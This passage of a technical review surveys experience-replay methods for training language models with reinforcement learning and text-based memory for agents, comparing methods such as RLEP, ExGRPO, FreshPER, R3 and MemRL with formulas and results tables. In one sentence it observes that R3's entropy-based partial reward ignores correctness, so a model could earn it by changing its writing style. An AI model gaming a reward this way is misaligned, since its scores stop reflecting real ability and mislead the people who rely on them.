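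### Replaying a finished run

Stored attempts can come from a stronger model than the one learning from them. In *RLEP* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2025), they come from a model that has finished training, and the model that learns from them starts training again from the beginning.

Zhang, Fu and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 400 steps with an improved version of GRPO, then used the trained model to generate 64 answers to each question. They kept the verified correct answers, requiring at least two per question, and restarted training from the original model. At each step, the model generated 16 new answers per question, and the system added 2 stored correct answers and computed the advantages over all 18.

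The stored answers matter most on hard questions. If all 16 fresh answers are wrong, every advantage is zero and ordinary GRPO gets no training signal from them. Adding two correct stored answers makes the mean reward 2/18 = 0.11 and the standard deviation 0.31, so each stored answer gets an advantage of +2.83 and each fresh answer gets −0.35. If all 16 fresh answers are correct, adding two more correct ones leaves every advantage at zero.

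The restarted model matched the first run's best score on AIME 2024 by step 135, while the first run needed 380 steps. It passed the first run's best score on AIME 2025 after 50 steps and finished higher on all three tests.

| Test | First run (%) | RLEP (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 38.2 | 39.9 |
| AIME 2025 | 19.8 | 22.3 |
| AMC 2023 | 77.0 | 82.2 |

Replay added less than 5 seconds to a step of about 160 seconds, but this excludes the computing needed to build the pool. Including the first run, RLEP took 535 steps to reach an accuracy on AIME 2024 that ordinary training reached in 380, and it also had to generate 64 answers per question. RLEP saves computing only when the first run was already done for another reason, or when several later runs share its pool. The AIME gains are also small, since each year's test has only 30 problems, and the AIME figures are the highest points on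 each curve. Adding failed answers to the pool brought no measurable benefit.

A later study helps explain why the restarted model caught up so quickly. In *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts*, Sheng, Gu and colleagues (2026) saved every attempt from a 1,000-step run of MaxRL, a relative of GRPO, on a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. They then tried to reproduce the run from those attempts alone.

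Repeating the same reinforcement learning updates raised accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, at first, but accuracy then fell almost to zero by step 100. With capped importance weights, the copy's accuracy followed the original's until about step 600 and then dropped sharply. Sheng and colleagues attribute the failure to the baseline. Subtracting a baseline has no effect on average when the current model wrote the attempts. Once the copy differs slightly from the model that wrote them, the baseline pushes it further away, and each update can widen the gap.

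Sheng and colleagues then dropped the rewards and trained the copy to give higher probability to every saved attempt, right or wrong. With one update per batch, in the original order, the copy followed the original learning curve with average gaps of 0.2 to 1.1 percentage points on four benchmarks. The method works because later attempts come from a better model, so imitating them brings the copy closer to that model. When the researchers presented the batches in reverse order, accuracy on MATH-500 rose from about 57% to 70% within 100 updates, then fell back to 57% as the copy reached the early attempts.

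Training the copy repeatedly on only the last batch, 0.1% of the saved attempts, brought it within one point of the final model on three benchmarks. A smaller model, SmolLM2-360M, needed the last 50 batches to get as close on grade-school mathematics. This suggests that most of the compute in reinforcement learning goes into finding better behaviour, and that a model can learn that behaviour from saved examples with much less compute.

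That strengthens the case for keeping attempts, but it makes RLEP's fast start weaker evidence for mixing stored answers with fresh attempts. Imitating a pool of answers from a finished model should be enough to bring a new model to roughly the same level quickly. Zhang, Fu and colleagues did not compare RLEP with fine-tuning on the pool first and then continuing with fresh attempts. RLEP's higher final scores are better evidence for mixing the two.

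### Replay in a large training system

In *ReFlow*, Tian, Su and colleagues (2026) criticize the limited scale and scope of Arnal and colleagues' study. They built replay into a system that ran on up to 128 processors, and first tried reusing a fixed fraction of the previous step's attempts. This made Qwen3-4B learn more slowly and finish with a lower score.

ReFlow uses stored attempts mainly to keep trainers working when fresh attempts arrive late. The stored share of a batch varies with supply but can't exceed half, which limits the average attempt to two uses. Each stored attempt has half the weight of a fresh one in the loss, so replay contributes a third of the total weight in a batch that is half replay. ReFlow accepts attempts only from the latest version of the model and the one before it.

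Tian and colleagues give a simple argument for why some replay should help. Let *a* be the influence of stored attempts on an update. If fresh data are unbiased and have variance *F*, and stored data have variance *S* and bias *b*, the expected squared error is at most

(1 − *a*)² × *F* + *a*² × (*S* + *b*²)

Increasing *a* slightly from zero reduces the first term by about 2*aF*, while the second term grows only with *a*², so a small amount of replay always lowers this limit on the error. If *F* and *S* are both 1 and *b*² is 2, the best *a* is 0.25 and the limit falls from 1 to 0.75. This assumes that errors in fresh and stored data are uncorrelated. Arnal and colleagues include the constant *c* because stored attempts are correlated, so the real benefit is probably smaller.

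On mathematics problems, ReFlow processed 1.19 to 2.06 times as many tokens per second as the systems Tian and colleagues compared it with. The gains were largest for an 8-billion-parameter model and smallest for one with 32 billion. For agents that wrote programs over several turns, ReFlow processed 1.07 to 1.92 times as many tokens per second. On the 8-billion-parameter model, the trainers were idle 15.5% of the time with ReFlow, compared with 55.8% with a leading asynchronous system.

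Throughput overstates the benefit of replay, because it counts a token twice if the trainer processes it twice. The 8-billion-parameter model also reached a similar training reward in much less time, which is more convincing. But ReFlow also moves processors between generation and training during a run and schedules generation more efficiently, and Tian and colleagues did not measure how much of the speed-up came from replay. They judged learning by training reward instead of accuracy on new problems.

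Training on older attempts can provide some of the time savings expected from replay, even if each attempt is used only once. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* describes a method that generates enough attempts for 1,024 updates at once, trains on each attempt once, and does this only four times in a run. This saves time by switching less often between generation and training. Loosening the clipping alone caused training to collapse. Training stayed stable when the method also ignored any below-average attempt containing a token whose probability had fallen below one ten-thousandth of its original value. Across five models, training was on average 1.53 times as fast as with standard GRPO, and accuracy was equal or higher on four.

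### How much reuse is too much

The successful buffers used each attempt only a few times. ReFlow's cap allows two uses on average, Yoo and colleagues' setting gives 1.5, and the five-to-three split implies 1.8 if the six-to-two split was balanced. DQN used each transition eight times. The theory can justify four or six uses when generation takes a lot of compute, but only if old attempts become noisy slowly.

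Higher replay ratios also need different training settings. *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a common limit of 20 on the size of an advantage does no harm with fresh data, because advantages almost never reach it. With a buffer, stale attempts produced extreme advantages, and training was stable only with a limit of 0.2. Removing the usual penalty for moving away from a reference model also improved results with replay. At high replay ratios, Arnal and colleagues found that Asymmetric REINFORCE, a loss without importance weights, gave steadier learning than GRPO.

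The safe amount of reuse depends heavily on the loss. Sheng and colleagues could train on a single batch many times by imitation, but reinforcement learning on saved attempts collapsed even with one pass. Both results come from small models on tasks with automatic verifiers. Tian and colleagues used the largest model, but they reported learning curves only up to 14 billion parameters and tested the 32-billion-parameter model only for speed. Agents that work for hours would gain most from reuse because their attempts take the most compute to generate, but they also produce long trajectories, where importance weights are least reliable.

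## Which attempts to keep, replay and discard

Choosing stored attempts at random brings little benefit. When Yoo and colleagues added randomly chosen attempts to the fresh ones in each batch, a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose only from 15.75% to 16.19%. *Headroom-Drift Replay* (Park and Chang, 2026) gives two reasons why a stored attempt can be a poor choice. The model may have little left to learn from it, or may have changed so much that the attempt is no longer reliable for training. Researchers disagree about how to measure either problem.

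### Questions solved about half the time

ExGRPO, the method of Zhan and colleagues, selects a question and then one of its stored answers. They based both choices on preliminary experiments with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They trained three copies of the model, each on questions from one range of difficulty. The copy trained on questions with a success rate of 25% to 75% averaged 42.3% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 41.6% for the copy trained on harder questions and 41.1% for the one trained on easier questions. Training on all the questions raised the average to 45.3%, so the variety of questions mattered more than their difficulty.

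They also had a larger model, Qwen3-32B, judge the reasoning behind correct answers. Valid reasoning tended to have lower entropy than invalid reasoning. Picking the lowest-entropy answer should therefore exclude some of the correct answers reached through invalid reasoning that cause the "snowball effect".

The method works as follows.

1. Store every correct answer, along with the question's latest success rate.
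2. Sort the stored questions into buckets by that success rate.
3. Retire any question that the model answers correctly on every attempt.
4. Pick a bucket with a probability proportional to e^(−(*s* − 0.5)²/2), where *s* is its success rate, and then pick a question from it at random.
5. Measure the current model's entropy on each stored answer to that question, and take the answer with the lowest entropy.
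6. Have the current model write seven new answers to the question, and compute advantages over all eight.

ExGRPO takes half the questions in each batch from the store. The other half are new questions with eight fresh answers each. Replayed answers make up only one-sixteenth of all answers, so the method saves almost no generation. It is meant to make the model learn more from each step, and with the 7-billion-parameter model the average training step took 19% longer.

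Replay starts only after the model has answered more than 35% of a batch correctly, because early successes are more likely to be of poor quality. Zhan and colleagues also replace the importance weight *w* of each replayed token with a policy-shaping function:

*f*(*w*) = *w* / (*w* + 0.1)

Without shaping or clipping, a token's influence on the update is proportional to *w*. Differentiating the shaping function shows that shaping makes this influence proportional to 0.1*w*/(*w* + 0.1)² instead.

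| Importance weight | Influence without shaping | Influence with shaping |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.08 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.08 |

Shaping concentrates the update on tokens that the model has become less likely to write. This is meant to preserve exploration, because training on confident answers would otherwise lower entropy. It also weakens replay overall, because a token whose probability has not changed has only a twelfth of its usual influence.

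The table gives average scores on the six mathematics benchmarks for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

| Version | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| No replay | 45.3 |
| ExGRPO | 48.3 |
| Random choice of question | 46.7 |
| Random choice of answer | 46.3 |
| Random choice of both | 46.1 |
| Highest-entropy answer | 46.0 |
| No importance weights | 47.1 |
| Replay share of 25% | 46.4 |
| Replay share of 75% | 44.8 |
| No shaping | 41.2 |

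The model did worse with a replay share of 75% than with no replay, which Zhan and colleagues attribute to too little exploration. Removing the shaping function lowered performance much more, which suggests that replay helped only when its influence on each update was small.

The smaller differences in the table may be noise. In another test, Zhan and colleagues widened the curve in step 4 by raising its standard deviation from 1 to 1.5, and the score fell by about two points, to 46.2%. But both curves are almost flat over the possible success rates. If all seven buckets contain questions, the change raises the chance of picking the hardest bucket from 13.7% to 14.0% and lowers the chance of picking the middle one from 14.7% to 14.5%. A change this small could hardly have lowered the score by two points, so most of the drop is probably random variation between training runs. In that case,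 the experiment can't establish which selection rule is best.

The overall benefit of ExGRPO is better supported. Zhan and colleagues trained five models from their ordinary starting points, and ExGRPO beat on-policy training in mathematics on all five, by 2.7 to 5.3 points. They also report an average gain of 7.6 points on tests outside mathematics, but much of this comes from Llama-3.1-8B, whose on-policy training collapsed. That model scored 30.8% with ExGRPO and 1.2% with on-policy training. The gain for Qwen2.5-Math-7B was 1.9 points.

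### Results that were unusual for their question

Yoo and colleagues store individual attempts and rank them by the size of their advantage, ignoring its sign. If one attempt in a group of eight succeeds, it has an advantage of +2.65, while each failure has −0.38. If four succeed, each success has an advantage of +1 and each failure has −1. The rule therefore favours rare successes on hard questions and rare failures on easy ones. The chance of selection is proportional to the square root of the advantage's size, so an attempt with an advantage of 2.65 is 1.6 times as likely to be replayed as one with an advantage of 1.

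This rule is compatible with ExGRPO's focus on questions with a 50% success rate because it ranks individual attempts rather than whole groups. Attempts at those questions give the strongest signal as a group, but the strongest individual signals come from groups in which most attempts succeed or most fail.

The rules conflict over rare successes. Zhan and colleagues found that correct answers to hard questions tended to have higher entropy, which they treat as a warning sign of bad reasoning. Yoo and colleagues replay such answers more often and check only the final result.

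The comparison between random and prioritized replay is fair because both replayed the same number of attempts. Prioritizing raised average accuracy from 16.19% to 16.58%. The chance of solving a problem at least once in 8 or 16 tries rose more, from 28.96% to 32.35%. Both results come from a single training run.

Yoo and colleagues also compared replay with plain GRPO at an equal number of training tokens, using a 4-billion-parameter model and three training runs. Replay scored 0.75 points higher on four sets of competition problems, although it had seen 14% fewer training questions. One run with an 8-billion-parameter model showed no gain. They link this to the mix of question difficulty at the start of training, which suited the rule less well for that model.

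### High rewards, discounted by age

*Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* describes FreshPER, which gives each stored attempt a priority of

(|reward| + ε) × e^(−age/τ)

Here ε is a small constant that keeps every priority above zero, and τ sets how quickly priority falls with age. At the usual τ of 500, priority halves every 347 training steps. An attempt's chance of selection is proportional to its priority raised to the power 0.6.

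The decay comes from an upper limit on how many fresh attempts a set of stale ones is worth. That limit shrinks exponentially as the current policy diverges from the old one. FreshPER assumes that the policies diverge at a steady rate, so it uses an attempt's age as a proxy for divergence.

The reward part of FreshPER's formula adds little information when an attempt can only pass or fail. With rewards of 1 and 0, FreshPER replays almost only successes and prefers recent ones. With rewards of +1 and −1, it ranks attempts purely by age. The reward matters more in tasks such as Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle with scores from −1 to 3.

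The table gives the highest score during training on four of the seven main tasks.

| Task | No replay | Priority without decay | FreshPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions with a search engine | 0.508 | 0.336 | 0.742 |
| AIME mathematics problems | 0.205 | 0.168 | 0.242 |
| Sokoban, easier version | 0.493 | −0.907 | 2.304 |
| FrozenLake, navigating from images | 0.270 | 0.250 | 0.630 |

Prioritized replay without decay did worse than no replay on all seven tasks. Both replay versions made the same number of updates, so this is good evidence that a system must limit the age of what it replays. The comparison with no replay is less fair because FreshPER made two more updates after each update on fresh attempts, giving it three times as many updates for the same amount of new experience. The replay runs for the smallest models and AIME also used settings adjusted for stale data. Peak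 scores can also overstate performance, since training can deteriorate after the peak. Replay brought no meaningful benefit on two easy tasks, one of which the model could already do.

### Room left for improvement

Park and Chang store whole groups and rank them by "headroom", which measures how far training could still move token probabilities in the right direction. If a token has probability *p*, its headroom is 1 − *p* in an above-average attempt and *p* in a below-average one. A group's headroom is the average over all its tokens.

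Because language models give high probabilities to most of the tokens they write, the measure gives the highest rank to questions that the model mostly fails. If the average token probability is 0.9 and all answers are equally long, a group with two correct answers out of eight has a headroom of 0.25 × 0.1 + 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.70, while a group with six correct answers has 0.30. The measure also ranks a low-confidence correct answer above a high-confidence one, the reverse of ExGRPO's rule.

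A separate test excludes groups that no longer fit the current model. Like M2PO, it squares the logarithm of each token's importance weight and skips the group if the average square exceeds a threshold. Squaring keeps positive and negative logarithms from cancelling out. If half the logarithms are +0.2 and half are −0.2, their average is zero, but the average of their squares is 0.04.

The threshold also limits how outdated a stored ranking can be. Park and Chang prove that a group's current headroom differs from its original value by at most the square root of the measured drift. With a threshold of 0.04, for example, the two values differ by at most 0.2 for any accepted group.

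### Five attempts under three rules

Suppose a model makes a group of eight attempts at each of four questions, and receives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Five of these attempts are candidates for replay.

| Attempt | Question | Result | Correct in its own group | Correct in the latest group | Age in steps | Entropy now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | Right | 1 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 300 | 0.20 |
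| B | 1 | Right | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 5 | 0.35 |
| C | 2 | Right | 1 of 8 | 1 of 8 | 8 | 0.60 |
| D | 3 | Wrong | 7 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 2 | 0.30 |
| E | 4 | Right | 6 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 1 | 0.25 |

The next table ranks them, with each rule's score in brackets. The score is the relative weight of the question's bucket for ExGRPO, the priority with τ = 500 for FreshPER, and the size of the advantage for Yoo and colleagues' rule.

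| Attempt | ExGRPO | FreshPER | Size of advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1st (1.00) | 4th (0.55) | Deleted as too old |
| B | Passed over for A | 2nd (0.99) | 3rd (1.00) |
| C | 3rd (0.93) | 3rd (0.98) | Joint 1st (2.65) |
| D | Never stored | 5th (about 0) | Joint 1st (2.65) |
| E | 2nd (0.97) | 1st (1.00) | 4th (0.58) |

Yoo and colleagues' system would have deleted ExGRPO's top-ranked attempt 290 steps earlier. One of the top two attempts by size of advantage is a failure, and ExGRPO never stores failures. In practice, all three systems choose partly at random, so a high rank only makes selection more likely. ExGRPO and FreshPER often give attempts such similar scores that their order makes little difference.

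Measuring drift directly could resolve the disagreement over attempt A. If the current model gives the attempt's tokens about the same probabilities as the old model did, the attempt is still usable despite its age.

### Keeping less than a whole attempt

Some systems avoid stale answers by storing only part of the experience. Wan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Buffer Matters*, describe a method called BAPO, which is unrelated to the 2025 method of the same name. It builds each training batch from three sources:

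- fresh groups that contain both correct and wrong answers;
- questions that the model used to fail almost always, which the current model attempts again at regular intervals, and which enter the batch if its success rate has risen above a threshold but is still below 100%;
- stored answers from the last three steps, which fill any remaining space.

The stored answers must come from questions within a set range of success rates, which moves from easier to harder questions as the model improves.

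The second source targets questions that have just come within reach. Like Prompt Replay, it reuses questions but not answers.

Wan and colleagues report that BAPO improved on GRPO by an average of 12.5% on mathematics, number puzzles and geometry problems with diagrams. They trained the competing methods with identical parameters, which makes the comparison fairer than one with published scores. However, a comparison at equal training steps would not account for the computation used by the extra attempts. They also report that BAPO solved 40.7% of the problems that the base models consistently failed, but ordinary GRPO would solve some of those too, so this figure doesn't show how much replay contributed.

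Dou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving RL Exploration for LLM Reasoning through Retrospective Replay*, store the beginnings of answers. Early in training, a model's answer to a hard problem may begin with a good idea but carry it out wrongly. Training then lowers the probability of the whole answer, including the good idea, so the model may no longer try that idea by the time it is capable enough to use it.

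The method uses the value network from Proximal Policy Optimization, which predicts future reward. After each attempt, the system stores the text up to the point where the predicted reward is highest. Later, the model continues from that point and is trained only on the continuation. Stored beginnings helped most when the model started from them 40% of the time.

On APPS+, a set of programming problems, this raised the share solved from 31.7% to 35.2%. Part of the gain came from stored beginnings of reference solutions, which ordinary training did not have. With only the model's own beginnings, the score was 34.2%, so about 2.5 of the 3.5 points came from reusing its own experience. The gain on MATH was one point.

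*Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes EAPO, which keeps a model from an earlier, completed training run instead of storing text, and uses that model to correct single tokens. A new model, starting from the same base, writes an answer, and the system compares the two models' probabilities for each token. If the new model's probability is more than 1.65 times the earlier model's, the system discards the token and draws a replacement from the earlier model.

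EAPO assists one answer in each group of 16 by replacing some of its tokens, trains on that answer only if it is correct, and stops assisting after 60 steps. It replaced fewer than 4% of tokens in the assisted answers, and more than 70% of those answers were correct. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, EAPO averaged 43.3% on three mathematics tests, compared with 42.1% for replaying whole successful answers from the earlier model and 40.6% for training without either.

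The comparison with whole-answer replay is fair because both methods draw on the same earlier model. It suggests help adapted to the new model's own answer is somewhat more useful than a fixed text. The comparison with ordinary training leaves out all the compute used in the earlier run. Using the earlier model for token-by-token guidance throughout training scored 40.6%, so access to a better model alone doesn't explain the gain.

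### What to do with failures

Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that ExGRPO may miss useful failures by storing only successes. Hindsight experience replay, an older reinforcement learning method that Yang and colleagues summarize, uses failures by relabeling a failed attempt with the goal it did reach. If a robot arm pushes a block to the wrong place, the attempt becomes a correct example of pushing it there. This method is harder to apply to mathematics, because a wrong answer to one problem is seldom the answer to another problem worth solving.

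*R3* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses failures in three ways. The first restores the training signal in groups where every answer has the same reward. The system adds stored correct answers to the same question when all the fresh answers are wrong, as RLEP does, and adds stored failures when all are correct.

The second way is for questions whose past attempts had a low average reward. The system puts an earlier wrong answer into the prompt and asks the model to examine the mistake and try again.

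The third gives partial rewards to answers that ran out of space before reaching a conclusion. An unfinished answer gets a larger reward the more answers it beats. One answer beats another if its most uncertain tokens have higher entropy but its average entropy is lower, because Jiang and colleagues expect good reasoning to explore at a few decision points and be steady elsewhere. The reward does not depend on whether the reasoning is correct, so a model could earn it by changing how it writes.

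Jiang and colleagues removed each part of a 1.5-billion-parameter model's training in turn. Its score on AIME 2024 fell from 47.5% to 35.6% without stored answers, 41.3% without past mistakes in prompts, and 36.9% without partial rewards. The first test removed stored successes and failures together, so it does not show that replaying failures helped.

Other studies raise doubts about training on failed attempts. RLEP gained nothing measurable from failed answers, and EAPO did worse on AIME 2024 when it also trained on assisted answers that were wrong. Yoo and colleagues do replay failures, but only those at most 10 steps old. Recent failures may be more useful because the model is still likely to repeat them, although none of these studies tested this directly.

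### When to discard

A buffer that deletes its oldest attempts only when full has no fixed age limit. Yoo and colleagues store attempts only from groups with mixed results. Such groups made up 34% of the total for their smallest model and 49% for their 4-billion-parameter model. When fewer groups qualify, a fixed-size buffer fills more slowly and holds older attempts, so the researchers delete attempts that pass an age limit and keep the size limit only as a backup.

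Tests on the 1.7-billion-parameter model favoured a limit of 10 steps. Raising the limit to 60 lowered average accuracy from 16.58% to 15.28%, and clipping affected replayed tokens 15 times as often as fresh ones. A limit of one step gave nearly the same accuracy as 10, but a lower chance of solving a problem at least once.

FreshPER allows much older attempts. After 10 steps, an attempt still has 98% of its original priority. When the buffer reaches its limit of 50,000 attempts, FreshPER deletes the one with the lowest current priority, so it can delete a recent failure before an older success. The best rate of decay depended on the task. In the easier Sokoban puzzle, the peak score was 2.30 when the decay constant τ was 500, but −0.90 when it was 1,500. In a text version of FrozenLake, τ = 1,000 worked best and τ = 500 worst. A step changes the model by different amounts in different systems,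 so a good age limit for one may be wrong for another.

Park and Chang's drift test avoids this problem, but the system must run the current model on every candidate it tests. To limit this computation, it tests candidates in order of headroom and stops when it has enough. Rejected groups stay in the buffer until newer ones replace them.

ExGRPO has no age limit and discards questions once the model has mastered them. To check whether this made the model forget, Zhan and colleagues put 10% of the retired questions back into training every 25 steps. The mathematics score fell by three points and the score on other subjects by about one, so they found no sign that revisiting mastered questions helps. Dou and colleagues delete the stored beginning of a solution once the model has completed it successfully. They keep at most five beginnings per problem, and when a sixth arrives, they remove the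 one the model has tried most often.

### Which comparisons are fair

Scores from different papers are a poor guide to which rule is best, even when the model and test are the same. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 31.6% with ExGRPO in Zhan and colleagues' tests. In the tests of *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning*, it scored 32.1% with plain GRPO and 37.2% with DAPO, an improved version of GRPO, though neither uses replay. The two papers used different training questions and settings, which affected the scores more than replay did.

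Comparisons with other groups' published models have the same weakness. In Zhan and colleagues' main results, ExGRPO scored 9.1 points higher than the published model from RePO, an earlier replay method. When they adopted RePO's training data, prompts and number of fresh attempts, the lead shrank to 2.1 points. Jiang and colleagues also compare R3 mostly with other groups' models, so their tests of R3's separate parts are better evidence than its ranking.

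Park and Chang made the broadest comparison of replay rules. In mathematics, their method had a higher average score than ExGRPO, DAPO, Wan and colleagues' BAPO, and unselective replay in two different amounts. It also beat GRPO with a larger supply of fresh attempts, so the gain did not come simply from more data. However, Park and Chang were testing their own method, and ExGRPO and BAPO change more than which attempts are used.

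The evidence for agents that use tools is weaker. On tasks that required searching for information, Park and Chang's method averaged 35.8% and unselective replay 35.5%, a difference they consider within the noise. The gap was larger with a 7-billion-parameter model (39.6% to 37.4%), but they took only four samples per question. They left ExGRPO and BAPO out of the search tests because the published code for both handles only single answers, not sequences of tool calls.

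## The case for keeping experience as text the agent reads

An agent can also learn from past attempts without training, by keeping a written record and reading the relevant parts during a new task. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* why this suits an agent in daily use. What the agent learns in one session should be available in the next, but retraining a large model after every session costs too much, and fine-tuning it on a few recent attempts tends to damage its general abilities. Updating a text file costs little and takes effect immediately.

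Text also gives people more control. A developer can read, correct or delete a stored lesson, and can add a memory to a model whose weights are private. But deleting a lesson doesn't undo all its effects, since the agent may have written later lessons while following it. Reading the store is a useful check only if the agent's behaviour depends on the content of the lessons.

### From attempt to prompt and back

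Most text memories work in five steps.

1. Write. After an attempt, the system saves the trajectory whole or has a language model turn it into a distilled lesson.
2. Index. The system computes an embedding of the task, which is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
3. Retrieve. For a new task, the system picks the memories whose embeddings are closest to the new one. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction.
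4. Insert. The system adds the chosen memories to the agent's prompt.
5. Revise. The system adds new memories and, in some designs, merges, rewrites or deletes old ones.

In Reflexion (2023), an early and simple version, the agent wrote a reflection on the feedback from one attempt and read it before trying the same task again. ExpeL (2024) carried lessons from one task to another. As Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, the agent first practises on a set of training tasks, with up to three retries each. It keeps its successful trajectories and draws general lessons from both successes and failures, and this store doesn't change after practice. On a new task, the agent reads the lessons along with the most similar successful trajectories.

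### Storing pages and procedures

*Contextual Experience Replay for Self-Improvement of Language Agents* (Liu, Si and colleagues, 2025) introduces CER, a memory for agents that operate websites. CER uses GPT-4o to extract two lists from each trajectory. One lists pages with their addresses and likely uses, and the other lists skills, which are short procedures with an example action for each step. GPT-4o writes the skills in general terms, such as how to reach any forum rather than a particular one. CER also gives it the existing store so that it doesn't record the same thing twice.

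In CER, GPT-4o reads the whole store alongside the new task and picks up to five pages and five skills to add to the agent's prompt. This retrieval step doesn't use embeddings.

Liu and colleagues tested CER on WebArena, a set of 812 tasks on five realistic websites, including a shop, a forum and a map service.

| Version | Source of experience | Success (%) | Extra input tokens (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
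| No memory | None | 24.3 | 0 |
| Offline | Human demonstrations | 33.4 | 5.8 |
| Online | The agent's earlier attempts | 33.2 | 11.2 |
| Hybrid | Both | 36.7 | 17.3 |

The hybrid version scored highest, but it also learned from people. The online version, which gained 8.9 points, is the better test of an agent learning from its own experience.

WebArena's designers wrote up to five tasks from each template, so memory might help only with near-copies of earlier tasks. Liu and colleagues therefore measured the share of forum templates in which the agent solved at least one task. It rose from 44.7% without memory to 60.0% with CER. With CER, the agent still solved 93% of the templates it could solve without memory, and the newly solved templates equalled 41% of that original number. This shows that the agent solved new kinds of task, although an attempt at one task in a template could still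 have helped with the next.

Learning from failed attempts did some harm. The success rate of a text-only version of CER rose from 31.4% to 33.5% when it learned only from attempts that the benchmark had marked as successful.

### Lessons from successes and failures

In *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025), a language model judges whether each attempt at a task succeeded, without seeing the correct answer. The system then extracts strategies that worked from attempts judged successful, and mistakes to avoid from those judged failures. Each memory has a title, a one-sentence description and a short explanation. The system retrieves memories by embedding similarity, adds new ones after each task, and never merges or deletes them.

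The table gives results on WebArena, without the map tasks, and on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems.

| Test and model | Success without memory (%) | Success with ReasoningBank (%) | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.5 | 48.8 | 9.7 → 8.3 |
| WebArena, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7 | 53.9 | 8.8 → 7.4 |
| WebArena, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.7 | 46.3 | 8.0 → 7.3 |
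| SWE-bench Verified, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34.2 | 38.8 | 30.3 → 27.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.0 | 57.4 | 21.1 → 19.8 |

On WebArena, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 42.1% with a memory of whole trajectories and 44.1% with Agent Workflow Memory (AWM), which stores general procedures from successful attempts.

On the 187 shopping tasks, ReasoningBank scored 46.5% when it learned only from successes and 49.7% when it also learned from failures, a difference of only six tasks. AWM fell from 44.4% to 42.2% when Ouyang and colleagues added failures. Together with the CER result, this suggests that a failed attempt is useful mainly when the system treats it as a failure and doesn't extract a procedure from it.

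The judge was right only 72.7% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues simulated more and less accurate judges. The agent's success rates were similar when the judge was between 70% and 90% accurate, and highest when it was perfect. They interpret this as robustness to the judge's errors. It could also mean that the agent's success depends little on the content of the lessons.

The agent also attempted each task five times and compared the attempts before writing lessons. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, this raised its single-attempt success rate on WebArena from 48.8% to 51.8%.

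### Ranking memories by results

A memory can closely match a task and still be no help with it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MemRL*, therefore give each memory a value, *Q*, that estimates how well the agent does after reading it. After each attempt, the system updates the value of every memory it inserted:

new *Q* = old *Q* + α × (reward − old *Q*)

Here α sets how quickly the value changes. If α is 0.2, a memory's value rises from 0.5 to 0.6 after a success, then falls to 0.48 after a failure.

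Retrieval has two stages. MemRL first finds the most similar memories above a minimum similarity, and the agent works without memory if there are none. It then ranks the candidates by

score = (1 − λ) × similarity + λ × *Q*

MemRL puts the two terms on the same scale before adding them, by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. Zhang and colleagues tried five values of λ, and 0.5 worked best. The table gives a worked example with three candidates.

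| Memory | Similarity | *Q* | Rescaled similarity | Rescaled *Q* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.3 | +1.22 | −0.93 | 0.15 |
| B | 0.85 | 0.8 | 0 | +1.39 | 0.69 |
| C | 0.80 | 0.4 | −1.22 | −0.46 | −0.84 |

Similarity alone would put A first, but MemRL prefers B because it has a better record.

In the main experiment, agents went through the same tasks ten times and received a reward after each attempt. In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues froze the memory and tested it on new tasks. The table gives success rates in percent. ALFWorld is a text simulation of household chores, and Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very hard academic questions.

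| Tasks | Repeated: no memory | Repeated: MemRL, tenth pass | New: no memory | New: similarity only | New: MemRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 48.5 | 59.5 | 48.5 | 47.9 | 50.8 |
| Operating system | 67.4 | 78.8 | 67.3 | 71.3 | 74.6 |
| Databases | 86.0 | 96.0 | 84.1 | 92.0 | 94.2 |
| ALFWorld | 77.7 | 94.9 | 83.6 | 95.0 | 97.9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 35.7 | 57.0 | – | – | – |

Little of the 21-point gain on Humanity's Last Exam comes from carrying lessons between questions. A version that used feedback only from earlier attempts at the same question, much like Reflexion, solved 61.0% of the questions at least once in ten passes, compared with 60.6% for MemRL. The questions have little in common, so a lesson from one seldom helps with another.

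On new tasks, memory ranked by value raised the average success rate from 70.9% to 79.4%. Retrieval by similarity alone reached 76.5%, so ranking by value added about 3 points.

The values are also hard to interpret. Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.86 between a memory's value and success on the task, but a memory can have a high value simply because the system retrieves it for easy tasks. When the agent reads several memories at once, the useless ones also get credit for a success, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge.

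### Whether agents use what they read

A better score with memory doesn't prove that the agent used the content of its memories. Zhao and colleagues tested whether agents use that content by altering the text and measuring how much performance changed. Their tests covered 13 models, nine environments and four memory systems: ExpeL, ReasoningBank, G-Memory (a shared memory for teams of agents) and Dynamic Cheatsheet (which keeps a sheet of useful heuristics and code).

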